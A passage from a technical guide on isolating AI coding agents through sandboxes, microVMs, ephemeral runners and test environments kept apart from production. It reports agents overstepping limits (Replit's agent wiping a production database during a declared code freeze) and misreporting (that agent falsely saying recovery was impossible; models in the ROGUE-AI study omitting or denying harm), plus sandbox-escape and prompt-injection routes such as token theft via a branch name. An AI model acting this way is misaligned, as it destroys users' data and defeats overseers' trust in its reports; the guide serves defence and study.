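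The easiest solution is to connect the agent's container to the host's daemon, but this removes much of the isolation. The daemon normally runs as root, the account with full control of the computer. The agent can use it to start a second container with the host's whole disk attached, then read the developer's SSH keys or delete the home directory. This attack doesn't need a flaw in the kernel or in Docker, because attaching host directories to a container is a standard Docker feature.

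Another option is to run a second daemon inside the agent's container. Developers often do this by starting the container in privileged mode, which turns off the system-call filter and the restrictions on devices and administrative powers. In May 2026, Daytona started all its containers in privileged mode. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this blocked four standard Linux protections, and that users couldn't restore them without changing Daytona's source code.

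Docker (2026) said it built Docker Sandboxes partly because agents need to run Docker. The product has used microVMs since January. Each agent can build and run containers inside its own microVM but has no access to the host's Docker daemon. If an agent starts a container with the whole disk attached, the container gets the microVM's disk, not the host's.

The agent can see only the project folder on the host's disk. By default it works without approval prompts, so it can install system packages and change settings unattended. If it breaks something, the developer can delete the sandbox and start another in seconds. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes a proxy on the host that keeps credentials out of the microVM. Docker now supports Ubuntu Linux as well as macOS and Windows. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026)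 reports that the company also runs these sandboxes on its own servers.

As with the built-in sandboxes, the project folder is still exposed. The agent works on the real files there, including any Git hooks that later run on the host.

### Comparisons of sandboxing tools

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski, compares four tools: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox give the agent a separate kernel. nono relies on the host's kernel, through Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. NVIDIA's OpenShell also uses Landlock, together with a system-call filter and a proxy that checks network requests. It can run in an ordinary container or a microVM.

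Red Hat (2026) tested what a microVM's separate kernel adds. It ran the same coding agent in three setups: OpenShell in an ordinary container, a microVM without OpenShell, and OpenShell inside a microVM. The microVM came from Kata Containers, part of a product Red Hat sells. The testers ran the attack commands themselves, so the results don't depend on whether a model could be tricked into running them.

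One attack used a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017. The flaw let a program with read-only access to a file change the copy that the kernel holds in memory. Containers started from the same image share that copy. With OpenShell alone, the attack altered a harmless text file, and a second container on the same machine then read the altered version. All of OpenShell's protections were on, but they depend on the kernel working correctly. The attack failed in both set-ups with a microVM.

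Red Hat labels the OpenShell result "host compromised", but the test showed only that one container could change what another read. An attacker could try the same on a program that other containers run, which would be far more serious.

The other attack read the secrets in the agent's environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) and sent them to another server. The microVM alone didn't stop this, because it doesn't check where network traffic goes, but OpenShell's proxy blocked the connection. Only the combined set-up stopped both attacks, though Red Hat had chosen one attack to suit each defence. Docker Sandboxes also combines a microVM with limits on network access.

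TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, tested Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two sandboxes that TNG had built against six attacks. None of the four blocked every attack, but TNG judged each to be better than no sandbox.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, informally surveyed 68 users of coding agents, mainly from his own professional and university circles, and found that only 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox. He also checked microVM tools on a Mac for 23 features that make a sandbox easier to use. Docker Sandboxes and his own tool, SideKernel, each had 19, and Microsandbox had 12. For example, to open the agent's web application in a browser, a Microsandbox user has to set up the connection before starting the sandbox. The tests recorded only whether each feature existed and didn't measure security.

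### Credentials inside the boundary

A separate kernel would not have saved PocketOS's database. If the agent had run in a microVM with the same token and an open network connection, the guest kernel would have sent its deletion request just as the host kernel did, and the hosting company's server would still have accepted it.

Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) also notes that an agent inside a container or microVM still holds every key it was given. A credential proxy prevents theft of those keys but not their misuse, so the production token has to be kept out of reach of both the proxy and the sandbox.

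### Which boundary to use

For a trusted project on a laptop, the main danger is a mistaken command, and the coding agent's built-in sandbox is usually enough. This argument appeared on shayon.dev in February 2026, on the grounds that such an agent is careless rather than hostile. It was weakened a little in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Prasakis notes that they found and exploited a chain of flaws. Those agents were being tested on hacking, so the case is weak evidence about routine coding. A microVM is still worth the extra effort if the project needs Docker or the developer wants to leave the agent unattended.

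An unknown repository calls for more caution because its author may be hostile. Its build scripts can run as soon as the agent installs or tests it, and might exploit a kernel flaw like the one in Red Hat's test. The safer choice is a microVM that contains only a fresh copy of the repository, with a short allowlist and no personal credentials. On Linux, gVisor is a reasonable alternative if the build works under it.

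On Macs, Docker runs ordinary containers inside a virtual machine, so code that escapes from a container doesn't get direct access to macOS. But the containers normally all share the same virtual machine, so the code could reach the developer's other containers.

A service that runs code for many customers is the hardest case to secure. Ordinary containers are too weak for it, because an attacker can open an account and try repeatedly, and one escape could expose every other customer's data. According to shayon.dev, either gVisor or microVMs are defensible, depending on the threat and the speed required. Prasakis says that Amazon uses Firecracker for two of its cloud computing services, and that E2B and Vercel use it for agent sandboxes. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own microVM. At this scale, start-up time and memory become significant expenses, and the operator also has to install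 security updates quickly and restrict outgoing traffic.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results apply only partly here, because they assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own server. They left out attacks by one customer on another, including those that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. A separate kernel doesn't necessarily stop such attacks, so a service whose customers have very sensitive data may need to give them separate physical machines.

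## Ephemeral runners

An ephemeral runner is a machine or container that a service creates for one task and destroys afterwards. The agent inside it works on a fresh copy of the project. If it wipes that copy, the developer loses the agent's work on the task but not the original files on their laptop. An agent in a sandbox or microVM on the laptop usually edits the real project folder, so a bad command can still destroy work there.

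Three of the main coding agents offer ephemeral runners. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a machine to run automated jobs such as a project's tests. OpenAI runs Codex cloud tasks in containers. Anthropic gives each Claude Code session on the web its own virtual machine.

### From the request to a working machine

When a developer assigns Copilot a bug report, the report's text enters the runner first, and it may contain instructions from an attacker. GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository (the project's files and their history) start the agent, and never shows the agent comments from anyone else. It also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments.

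Visible text can be just as dangerous. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report that asks the agent to run a script, which sends the latest commit message (the note attached to a saved version) to an outside server. Developers can set Copilot to start on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, so the agent may read a bug report before any person does.

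GitHub Actions next starts a machine from a fixed image, by default a standard Ubuntu Linux system, with nothing on it from earlier tasks. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how an organisation can choose the type of machine for all its repositories and stop individual repositories from changing it. The main risk at this step is a shortage of machines. A Copilot session normally queues for 15 to 40 seconds, but on 9 April 2026 the wait reached 54 minutes. GitHub (2026) estimates that the outage delayed about 84% of new sessions.

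The service then copies the repository onto the machine. The copy may lack some of the developer's work. For example, a Claude Code session started from a terminal normally takes the branch from GitHub, so it doesn't include commits that exist only on the laptop. The copy also includes any password that someone once saved in the repository. Copilot's cloud agent ignores the setting that administrators use to hide files from Copilot.

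If the project isn't on GitHub, Claude Code can upload the developer's local copy. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out unsaved changes to tracked files whose names suggest they hold credentials. Anthropic warns that on Windows outside the Linux subsystem, Claude Code uploads those changes too.

The next step is to install the project's dependencies, the outside packages it needs. Copilot can work out what to install by trial and error, but GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes this as slow and unreliable. Developers can instead list the steps in a repository file, and the runner carries them out before the agent starts. Installing packages at this stage may also bring malicious install scripts onto the machine.

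If a set-up step fails, Copilot skips the remaining ones and starts work anyway, so its tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the invoice bug. OpenAI says its Agents API, a service for developers who build their own agents, doesn't start the agent if a set-up command fails. That wastes less of the agent's time, but someone has to fix the set-up before any work gets done.

### Network access, secrets and time limits

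While the agent edits files and runs tests, the network access the runner allows and the secrets the agent holds determine what it can leak or damage. The table compares the defaults that GitHub, OpenAI's *Cloud environments* and Anthropic document.

| | Copilot cloud agent | Codex in the cloud | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network during set-up | Agent's firewall doesn't apply | Full internet | Package registries and other listed sites |
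| Network during work | GitHub's own hosts, package registries and a few related sites | None | Package registries and other listed sites |
| Secrets | Agent can read those assigned to it | Available to set-up scripts, then removed | Agent can read environment variables; "network secrets" stay outside the machine |
| Time limit | 59 minutes per session | No overall limit stated | No overall limit stated; about 40 minutes for one command |
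| Further automated jobs | Wait for a person's approval | Follow the repository's rules | Follow the repository's rules |

Users who turn on internet access for Codex's agent can limit it to chosen sites and to the types of request that normally only read data. These limits make uploads harder, but a program can still put stolen data in the URL it requests.

Claude Code's default allowlist includes every address under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, though it is described as a list for package managers. Anyone can rent storage under those domains, so a malicious package could probably send stolen code to an attacker's account there. A team can remove the default list and allow only the sites its project needs.

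Copilot's firewall covers only the programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not set-up steps or MCP servers. GitHub cautions that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot reports the address and the command to reviewers in its pull request.

The services also treat secrets differently. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that Copilot gets only the secrets an administrator has assigned to agents, not those for ordinary Actions workflows. This separation is useful because workflow secrets often grant the power to deploy. But most of the assigned secrets appear as environment variables, which any program the agent runs can read. GitHub hides their values in the session log, but a malicious package could still read them from the environment.

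Codex removes secrets after set-up, but a password that a set-up script had written into a configuration file would remain there, because removing the environment variable wouldn't delete the file.

Claude Code doesn't remove its environment variables, and Anthropic warns that anyone who uses the environment can read them. A developer can instead store an API key as a network secret, which a proxy outside the virtual machine adds to approved requests, as in Claude Code's local sandbox. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement to developers who build agents on its platform.

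Copilot's 59-minute limit is fixed, which caps the cost of a stuck agent but forces developers to split up long tasks. Claude Code instead limits the time for individual commands. By default, the agent waits at most 10 minutes for a command, which can then continue in the background for up to 30 more. Users can lengthen both periods.

### Why the result should be a branch

When the agent has finished with the invoice dates, its changes have to leave the machine. They should leave as a branch, a separate line of versions that doesn't affect the main one. A developer can then propose merging the branch by opening a pull request, which shows every changed line and lets others comment.

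Reviewing a pull request is better than approving each command because the reviewer sees one finished change, can take time over it, and can reject it just by closing the pull request. If the runner could deploy the change itself, a mistake could reach users before anyone had reviewed it.

Copilot can push commits to only one branch, and it can't approve or merge its own pull request. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either, so if a project requires approval, someone else has to give it. Copilot also scans its code for security flaws and exposed secrets before it finishes. Codex shows the user a summary and the changed lines, and the user chooses whether to open a pull request. Claude Code pushes a branch for the user to review, according to Anthropic.

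Logs should also be saved outside the machine, because the reviewer may need to know how the agent arrived at its change. Copilot signs its commits and links each to the session log. Claude Code adds a link to the session, unless the user turns this off.

An unmerged branch can still cause harm if it triggers other automated jobs. Many projects run workflows on every pull request, and some of those workflows have access to secrets that the agent's runner did not. If the agent changes the project's test script or the file that defines the workflow, an automatic run may execute the agent's code with those secrets.

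GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Workflows wait until someone with write access approves them. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off this requirement so that Copilot's work gets test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A safer way to get fast results is to let the agent run the tests on its own runner, which doesn't contain those secrets.

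Codex and Claude Code leave this control largely to the repository's settings. Comments can also start jobs. For example, OpenAI says the comment "@Codex fix this CI error" starts a Codex task (CI, or continuous integration, is the automated testing of each change).

Claude Code's optional auto-fix feature responds to failed tests and reviewers' comments on a pull request, and may post replies from the user's GitHub account. Some companies use tools that change their servers when an authorised person posts a certain comment. A reply from Claude Code could trigger such a tool and cause a deployment, even if the agent has no deployment credential. Anthropic advises users to consider turning auto-fix off in repositories that use these tools.

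### Keeping the Git credential off the machine

A runner needs permission to push its branch. The safest credential for this covers one repository and expires soon after the task. Someone who steals it can't use it on the company's other projects and has little time to use it. By default, GitHub limits Copilot's token to the repository where Copilot is working.

Attackers can steal a token even if it is short-lived, as a flaw in Codex showed. SC Media describes how researchers at the security company BeyondTrust put an attack in a branch name. When someone mentioned Codex in a comment on that branch, Codex created a container to review the code, and the attack extracted the container's short-lived GitHub token. SecurityWeek notes that an automated attack could steal and use the token before it expired. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025. OpenAI rated it critical and finished fixing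 it in January 2026.

Claude Code on the web keeps the user's real GitHub credential out of the virtual machine. Anthropic stores it, encrypted, on its own servers. Git inside the machine uses a substitute credential to authenticate to a proxy run by Anthropic.

When the agent runs `git push`, Git sends the new commits and the substitute token to the proxy. The proxy verifies the substitute and checks whether it permits this kind of operation. It then replaces the substitute with the real token and forwards the commits to GitHub. A malicious package on the machine could steal the substitute, but GitHub wouldn't accept it.

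The package could still push through the proxy while the session lasts, but the proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. It also blocks GitHub API requests about repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session.

However, the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update. When Anthropic launched the service, it said the proxy checked, for example, that pushes went only to the configured branch. Its current documentation tells users to set up branch protection on GitHub instead. Without branch protection, an agent with write access could push directly to the main branch. If the project automatically deploys every change made to the main branch, that push would reach production.

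Users can also undo the protection by accident. If they put their own GitHub token in the environment settings, Claude Code passes it unchanged into the machine, where any command can read it.

### Self-hosted runners and the danger of reuse

An organisation can run Copilot's agent on its own machines, for example to let it use an internal package registry. GitHub recommends ephemeral runners, which accept only one job each. Most of its customers set these up with a controller, a program that watches for waiting jobs and creates a runner for each. The runner registers with GitHub, runs its job and shuts down, and the controller removes it.

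Copilot's built-in firewall doesn't work on self-hosted runners, so an organisation that uses them has to turn it off and set up its own network restrictions. Without those restrictions, the agent may be able to contact every internal system that the runner can. Moving from GitHub-hosted to self-hosted runners can therefore make an agent more dangerous, even if the runners are ephemeral.

Reusing a runner saves setup time because the tools and packages from the last job are already there. But suppose the same machine runs jobs for several repositories in turn, and an agent fixing a small internal website installs a malicious package. The package's install script replaces `node`, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, with a version that works normally but also sends any passwords it finds to an attacker.

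When the job ends, the runner deletes the website's folder but leaves the altered `node` in place. The next job builds the company's payment system, and `node` reads the password for its private registry. A tampered package in the machine's cache could do the same, and so could a background process that the first job left running, by reading the second job's files as soon as they arrived.

A laptop carries the same risk. Anthropic warns that altered configuration files can take effect outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. A single-use machine avoids this because it is discarded before Claude Code starts again.

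Contamination also happens without an attacker. An agent might upgrade a tool to get one project's tests working, and the next project's tests might then pass only because of that upgrade. A web server left running from the first job might receive requests from the second job's tests, which would then be testing the first job's code. These mistakes are hard to trace because the cause is in an earlier job.

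### Contamination through shared caches

A new machine may not be clean, because the services save the result of the set-up and copy it onto later machines to avoid reinstalling the same packages for every task.

Claude Code runs the set-up script for the first session in an environment, then saves a snapshot of the disk and reuses it for about seven days. Codex caches the state of its container for up to 12 hours. On its Business and Enterprise plans, everyone who uses the environment shares this cache.

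If a malicious version of a package is on npm on Monday morning, the first Claude Code session of the day may install it, and the snapshot will then include it. Even if npm removes it by noon, new sessions would keep starting with it until the following Monday. Although the snapshot doesn't preserve running processes, it does preserve files, so a changed startup file could launch the malicious program again on each new machine. In Codex, the same package would last half a day at most but could affect a whole team.

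This risk comes from how the caches work and doesn't require a flaw in either service. Both services save the disk after set-up and before the agent starts, so changes the agent makes during one task don't carry over to another. The set-up script is therefore the main point of entry.

Teams can reduce the risk by fixing the exact version of each package. GitHub's example for Copilot caches npm packages but installs them with `npm ci`, which uses the exact versions listed in the project's lock file. The lock file normally also includes checksums, which let npm detect a package that someone has altered in the cache. They don't help if the package was already malicious when the developer added it to the lock file.

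Someone who discovers a bad package also has to clear the cache. Codex has a reset button for this, and Claude Code rebuilds its snapshot when the user changes the set-up script or the list of allowed sites. The next step is to find which earlier tasks used the contaminated copy. Cursor, which also runs agents in the cloud, records which saved environment each task started from, according to its *Cloud Agents Start 3x Faster with Builds*. With that record, a team can find the affected branches and review them again.

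### The costs of starting afresh

Each new runner has to start, copy the repository and install the dependencies before the agent can begin work. On Copilot, this setup also uses the customer's allowance of Actions minutes.

A prebuilt image avoids much of the installation. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) reports that such an image cut Copilot's start-up time by more than 20% in April, after a 50% improvement in March. If both figures measure the same wait, it fell by about 60% in total.

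Cursor goes further and keeps copies of the prepared environment ready in advance. In August 2026 it reported that its own environments started ten times faster but that the model's first output arrived only three times faster, evidently because starting the machine is only part of the wait. If an update breaks the installation, new agents use the last version that worked. This avoids a delay, but the agents may have older packages than the developer expects.

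A slightly longer set-up script can greatly increase the total set-up time. Claude Code saves a snapshot only if the set-up takes less than about five minutes. A team that starts 100 sessions a week would run a four-minute script roughly once, but a six-minute script would have to run in every session, bringing the week's total from four minutes to ten hours.

Ephemeral runners also make some faults harder to investigate. If a test fails once in fifty runs, the evidence may be in a temporary file or in the memory of a running program, and both disappear with the machine. In *Cloud Agent stopped running and could not be restored*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a reply warns that files stored only in a failed environment may be unrecoverable.

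Claude Code delays this loss by pausing an idle machine and saving its files instead of destroying it. If the user returns soon enough, the same machine resumes. If Anthropic has reclaimed it, the user gets a new machine with the old conversation but without the commands that were running. For important faults, the agent should copy logs and test output off the machine and commit its work often.

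### What remains after the runner is gone

Destroying a runner does not undo what it did to outside systems. A package the agent published stays on the registry, and a cloud server it rented keeps costing money. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

Destroying the runner can make damage to outside systems harder to repair, because it removes files that would show what the agent did. The session log may then be the only record on the agent's side, and it may not show everything a script did after the agent launched it. Investigators would also need the outside systems' logs.

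## Test environments kept apart from production

An agent needs to use some of the outside systems it can change when it runs tests. Many tests create, edit and delete records in a database, and some trigger a payment or an email. An isolated test environment lets the agent run these tests without affecting real users.

A test environment needs its own copy of the application, a database of invented or masked records, substitutes for outside services such as payment and email, and credentials that don't work on production systems. If any of these is missing, the agent has to skip part of the test or use its production equivalent.

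### The Replit deletion

Replit hosts applications and offers an agent that builds them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application for SaaStr, the software-business community he founded. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles.

At the time, a Replit application used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no way to enforce it, and the agent could still write to the database.

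The agent then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's databases ran on the hosting service Neon, which typically kept up to seven days of their history. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. After a deletion, reading the host's documentation is a safer way to find out what can be recovered than asking the agent.

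Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, but it can read a copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the application. But Replit first flags any change that could remove data, and the user has to approve it.

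Some older applications kept sharing databases for much longer. When a user copied an application, the copy inherited the original's database address, so both applications wrote to the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

An incident report alone can't establish whether an agent would have done the same damage without a shared database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests the causes given in such reports with a system called ROGUE-AI. It rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions, one with the suspected hazard and a control without it. Agents attempt the same task in both. A program then checks the files and database rows for harm, without relying on the agent's own account.

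In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search for executives. The agent's instructions include a code freeze. Preview, test and production share a database, as documented in a project file. The tests begin by recreating the executives table, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database instead.

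Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The models differed widely, and GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further sessions. The researchers also ran Codex and Claude Code unattended, three times each, and in both products the model stopped to ask permission because of the freeze. A careful model can avoid this accident, but a temporary database protects against careless ones too. When the researchers ran a script that always took the reckless action, it destroyed production records only if the database was shared.

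The whole study has 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Agents built on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each version at least three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Differences between the rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. A team choosing among models like these would probably prevent more harm by fixing the environment than by switching models.

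Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those cases, the agent did roughly what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, and the most common result was lost data. Kumar and colleagues' incident registry also lists 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Defences that search for malicious instructions can't help in these cases, because there are none.

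Wang and colleagues also tried changing one element at a time, using the rebuilds in which each model caused harm most often. Without any change, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of these sessions. They then added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but remained as high as 62% for the other models. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard made almost no difference. Only someone who knows about a hazard can write such a warning, though, and Lemkin had not known that his database was shared.

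A safe alternative helped little unless the user's request mentioned it. In projects that contained a command to run the tests on a temporary database, harm still occurred in 67% to 100% of sessions. When the request named the safe option, harm fell to between 17% and 60% of sessions. Teams should therefore make the isolated environment the default, so that the agent doesn't have to find it.

In about half of the rebuilds, the researchers also tested defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some, they wrote a variant of the scenario to get round the defence. The table combines the results for all five models.

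| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the adapted scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The checks on tools failed mostly where they matched the form of an action. For example, one check blocked a list of web paths, so the researchers moved the data to an unlisted path. The perfect score for approval is a best case, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that real people are less reliable.

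The harm rates describe these rebuilds and don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday work. Search agents found 253 publicly reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 199 qualified, mainly because a source confirmed them and the agent's own action had caused the harm. The researchers grouped them by setting and cause, chose the one or two best-documented incidents in each group, and added others. Public reports are a skewed sample, and the preference for well-documented incidents may skew it further.

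Claude Sonnet 5.5 rebuilt the incidents as tests, and a model from another company reviewed each one. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The two sets had similar overall rates of harm, but only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result in both versions, either recurring or not recurring. A single rebuild is therefore weak evidence about a particular incident, while the contrast between hazard and control across the whole set is much stronger evidence.

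Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 rebuilds. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 57. The 89% also includes 23 rebuilds in which older or weaker models caused the harm, and 16 in which the harm occurred only after further changes, such as giving the agent more turns.

### Data, substitutes and credentials

Developers can fill a test database with invented records, called synthetic data, or with a masked copy of production data, in which a program has replaced names and other personal details. Synthetic data can't expose a customer, and developers can include rare cases on purpose. A masked copy keeps oddities of real data that developers might not think to invent, such as an account with two owners. But masking protects only the columns someone chose to mask, so a free-text note may still contain a phone number, and an unusual payment may still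 identify the person who made it. Synthetic data are the better default for an agent with internet access.

A substitute payment service accepts the same requests as the real one but only records them in a ledger, so no money moves. A substitute email service saves messages in a local mailbox, where a test can check that the right customer would have received the right bill. ROGUE-AI uses substitutes like these, with fake credentials and with local files as the ledgers and mailboxes. Many payment companies also offer a test mode with its own keys. This mode behaves more like the real service than a substitute does, but the test environment needs internet access to reach it.

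Production systems should reject every credential in the test environment. At PocketOS, an agent working in staging found a token that also worked on production. A developer can check this by sending production a harmless read request with each test credential and confirming that the request is rejected.

Variable names and settings do not reliably show which system a program will change. On Replit, the development workspace and the published application both use the name `DATABASE_URL` for their database address, but the addresses differ. The workspace can also show `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while it uses the development database. An agent that relies on these labels could easily pick the wrong database, so the credential itself has to limit access.

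### Preview environments and database branches

A preview environment is a temporary running copy of an application, usually for one pull request. Supabase, a company that hosts databases and related services, explains in *Branching* how it creates these environments. Each preview gets its own database and API credentials. Supabase copies most settings from the main project but replaces the email password and the secrets for outside login services with placeholders. A preview therefore can't send real email unless someone supplies the real password.

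Supabase previews start without production data. When a developer opens a pull request, Supabase builds the preview's database by running the project's migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) and attaches any errors to the commit. It then adds sample records from a seed file. Supabase's *Working with branches* explains that this seeding happens only once, so the developer has to delete and recreate the preview to get clean data again. Supabase deletes the preview when the pull request closes.

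Some tests need data of realistic size, but copying a large database for every change would be slow and expensive. A database branch avoids this by sharing the original's data, a method that Neon's *Branching* calls copy-on-write. When someone creates a branch, Neon only records a pointer to the state of the original at that moment. The branch gets its own computing power and connection address.

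Neon fetches the shared page when the agent reads a record it hasn't changed. If the agent changes a record, Neon saves a new version of the page for that branch alone and leaves the original as it was. An agent that changes 1 GB of pages in a 100 GB database therefore uses about 1 GB of extra storage. Neon says that creating a branch takes seconds regardless of the database's size, and that heavy work on the branch doesn't slow production because it uses separate computing power.

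Unlike Supabase, Neon includes all production data in a branch by default. An agent can delete everything in the branch without harming production, but if it leaks the data, it exposes real customers' information.

Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a test feature that masks sensitive data in a branch. The user chooses a rule for each sensitive column, and Neon permanently replaces the values. The agent should get the connection address only after masking finishes. Masking can also violate the database's constraints. For example, if the application requires each customer to have a different email address, the masking has to generate unique ones.

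Old branches are also a risk because each may hold another copy of customer data. Neon's website suggests deleting a masked branch after one day, but branches that a program creates through the API don't expire unless the program sets a date. Neon also warns that resetting an ordinary branch restores the original data, so developers who masked it themselves have to mask it again after every reset.

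*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent adds a loyalty-tier column to a customer table and then assigns customers to tiers. Almost everyone ends up in the lowest tier, so the agent returns to the branch where the column is still empty, creates a new branch from it, and tries different thresholds.

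Current databases can't support the most intensive use of branches. Ang and colleagues compared Neon with Dolt, a database that keeps versions in a way similar to Git. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. But Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a search of 1,000 steps that needed many branches at once. Neon completed 3% of the steps because of its limit on simultaneous branches, and Dolt's PostgreSQL version completed 17% in two hours. A team that creates one branch per pull request is unlikely to notice these problems.

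### How substitutes hide faults

A substitute service behaves only as its author expected the real one to. If a substitute payment service approves every card immediately, the tests won't show what the application does when a bank declines a payment or takes a minute to reply.

Coding agents seem especially likely to use mocks, which stand in for other components in tests. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits made in 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks are often appropriate, so the difference doesn't prove that the agents' tests were worse. But a test with a mock is reliable only while the mock matches the real component, and later code changes can make them differ.

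Mocks can also contain errors that leave the test passing. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) analysed 660 sets of generated tests that ran successfully. Most of the coding agents' errors involved the checks on mocks, and more than 44% of the errors were missing checks. For example, a test of a billing page might replace the payment service with a mock and never check whether the page requested the right amount. In another error, an agent replaced a condition with a mock that always returned "true".

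A few tests against the payment company's test mode can show where the substitute is wrong. A separate automated job can run these tests so the agent never holds the key.

When a test environment is too bare, people start connecting real systems to it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation annoying during rapid development. One reply suggests connecting the published application to the development database, and another user confirms that this works. However, the setup gives the agent write access to live data again, because Replit's restriction covers only the database it manages as production.

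Agents can also use a production database where a disposable one is needed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, recounts a developer's report from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live Supabase database. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, and gave it the live database's address for the "shadow" database, which Prisma needs to be able to wipe and rebuild.

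Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 tool descriptions. Two tables disappeared completely because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated migrations. The site was a personal project, and much of the data was recovered from backups and other sources. The developer could have prevented the loss by giving Prisma a separate, empty database and limiting the agent to read-only access on the live one.

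### The final test run

A test can pass in the agent's environment for reasons unrelated to the change. The agent may have installed a missing package by hand, left a useful record in the database, or edited the test. The final run should therefore use a new environment, built only from the committed files and a fresh copy of the test data.

The service that performs this run should take the application code from the agent's branch and the tests from somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a protected main branch. The settings that decide which tests run should come from there too, since skipping a test has the same effect as deleting it. If the change makes an old test wrong, for instance because the company has deliberately changed a price, a person has to approve the new version of the test before the final run.

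An agent's own report is no substitute for keeping test environments apart from production. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of its 49 harmful sessions.

Even when the test files are protected, faulty or malicious application code could cause false results by interfering with the tests, because both often run in the same process. A separate program can inspect the database, the ledger and the mailbox after the application has stopped, much as ROGUE-AI checks for harm. Like any automated job that runs unreviewed code, the final run should have no access to production secrets.

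### A change to a billing table

Suppose a company's billing program charges subscribers every month. It once crashed partway through, and after someone restarted it, it charged several customers twice. A developer asks an agent to prevent duplicate charges. The `invoices` table has one row per charge, with the customer, subscription, month and amount.

An agent starts with a database branch that has production's structure but none of its data, and a seed file adds 40 invented invoices. The agent writes a migration that allows only one invoice per customer per month. The migration succeeds because no customer in the seed data has two invoices in the same month.

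The developer then creates a masked branch with 60,000 invoices. The masking replaces names and email addresses but keeps the months, amounts and subscriptions. The migration fails on this branch because 212 pairs of invoices break the new rule. In 200 of these pairs, the customer has two subscriptions and should receive two invoices. The agent therefore changes the rule to one invoice per subscription per month.

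The remaining 12 pairs are genuine double charges. Deleting the extra rows would let the migration succeed but would also erase the record of money the company owes. The developer tells the agent to mark those 12 rows as duplicates and exempt them from the rule.

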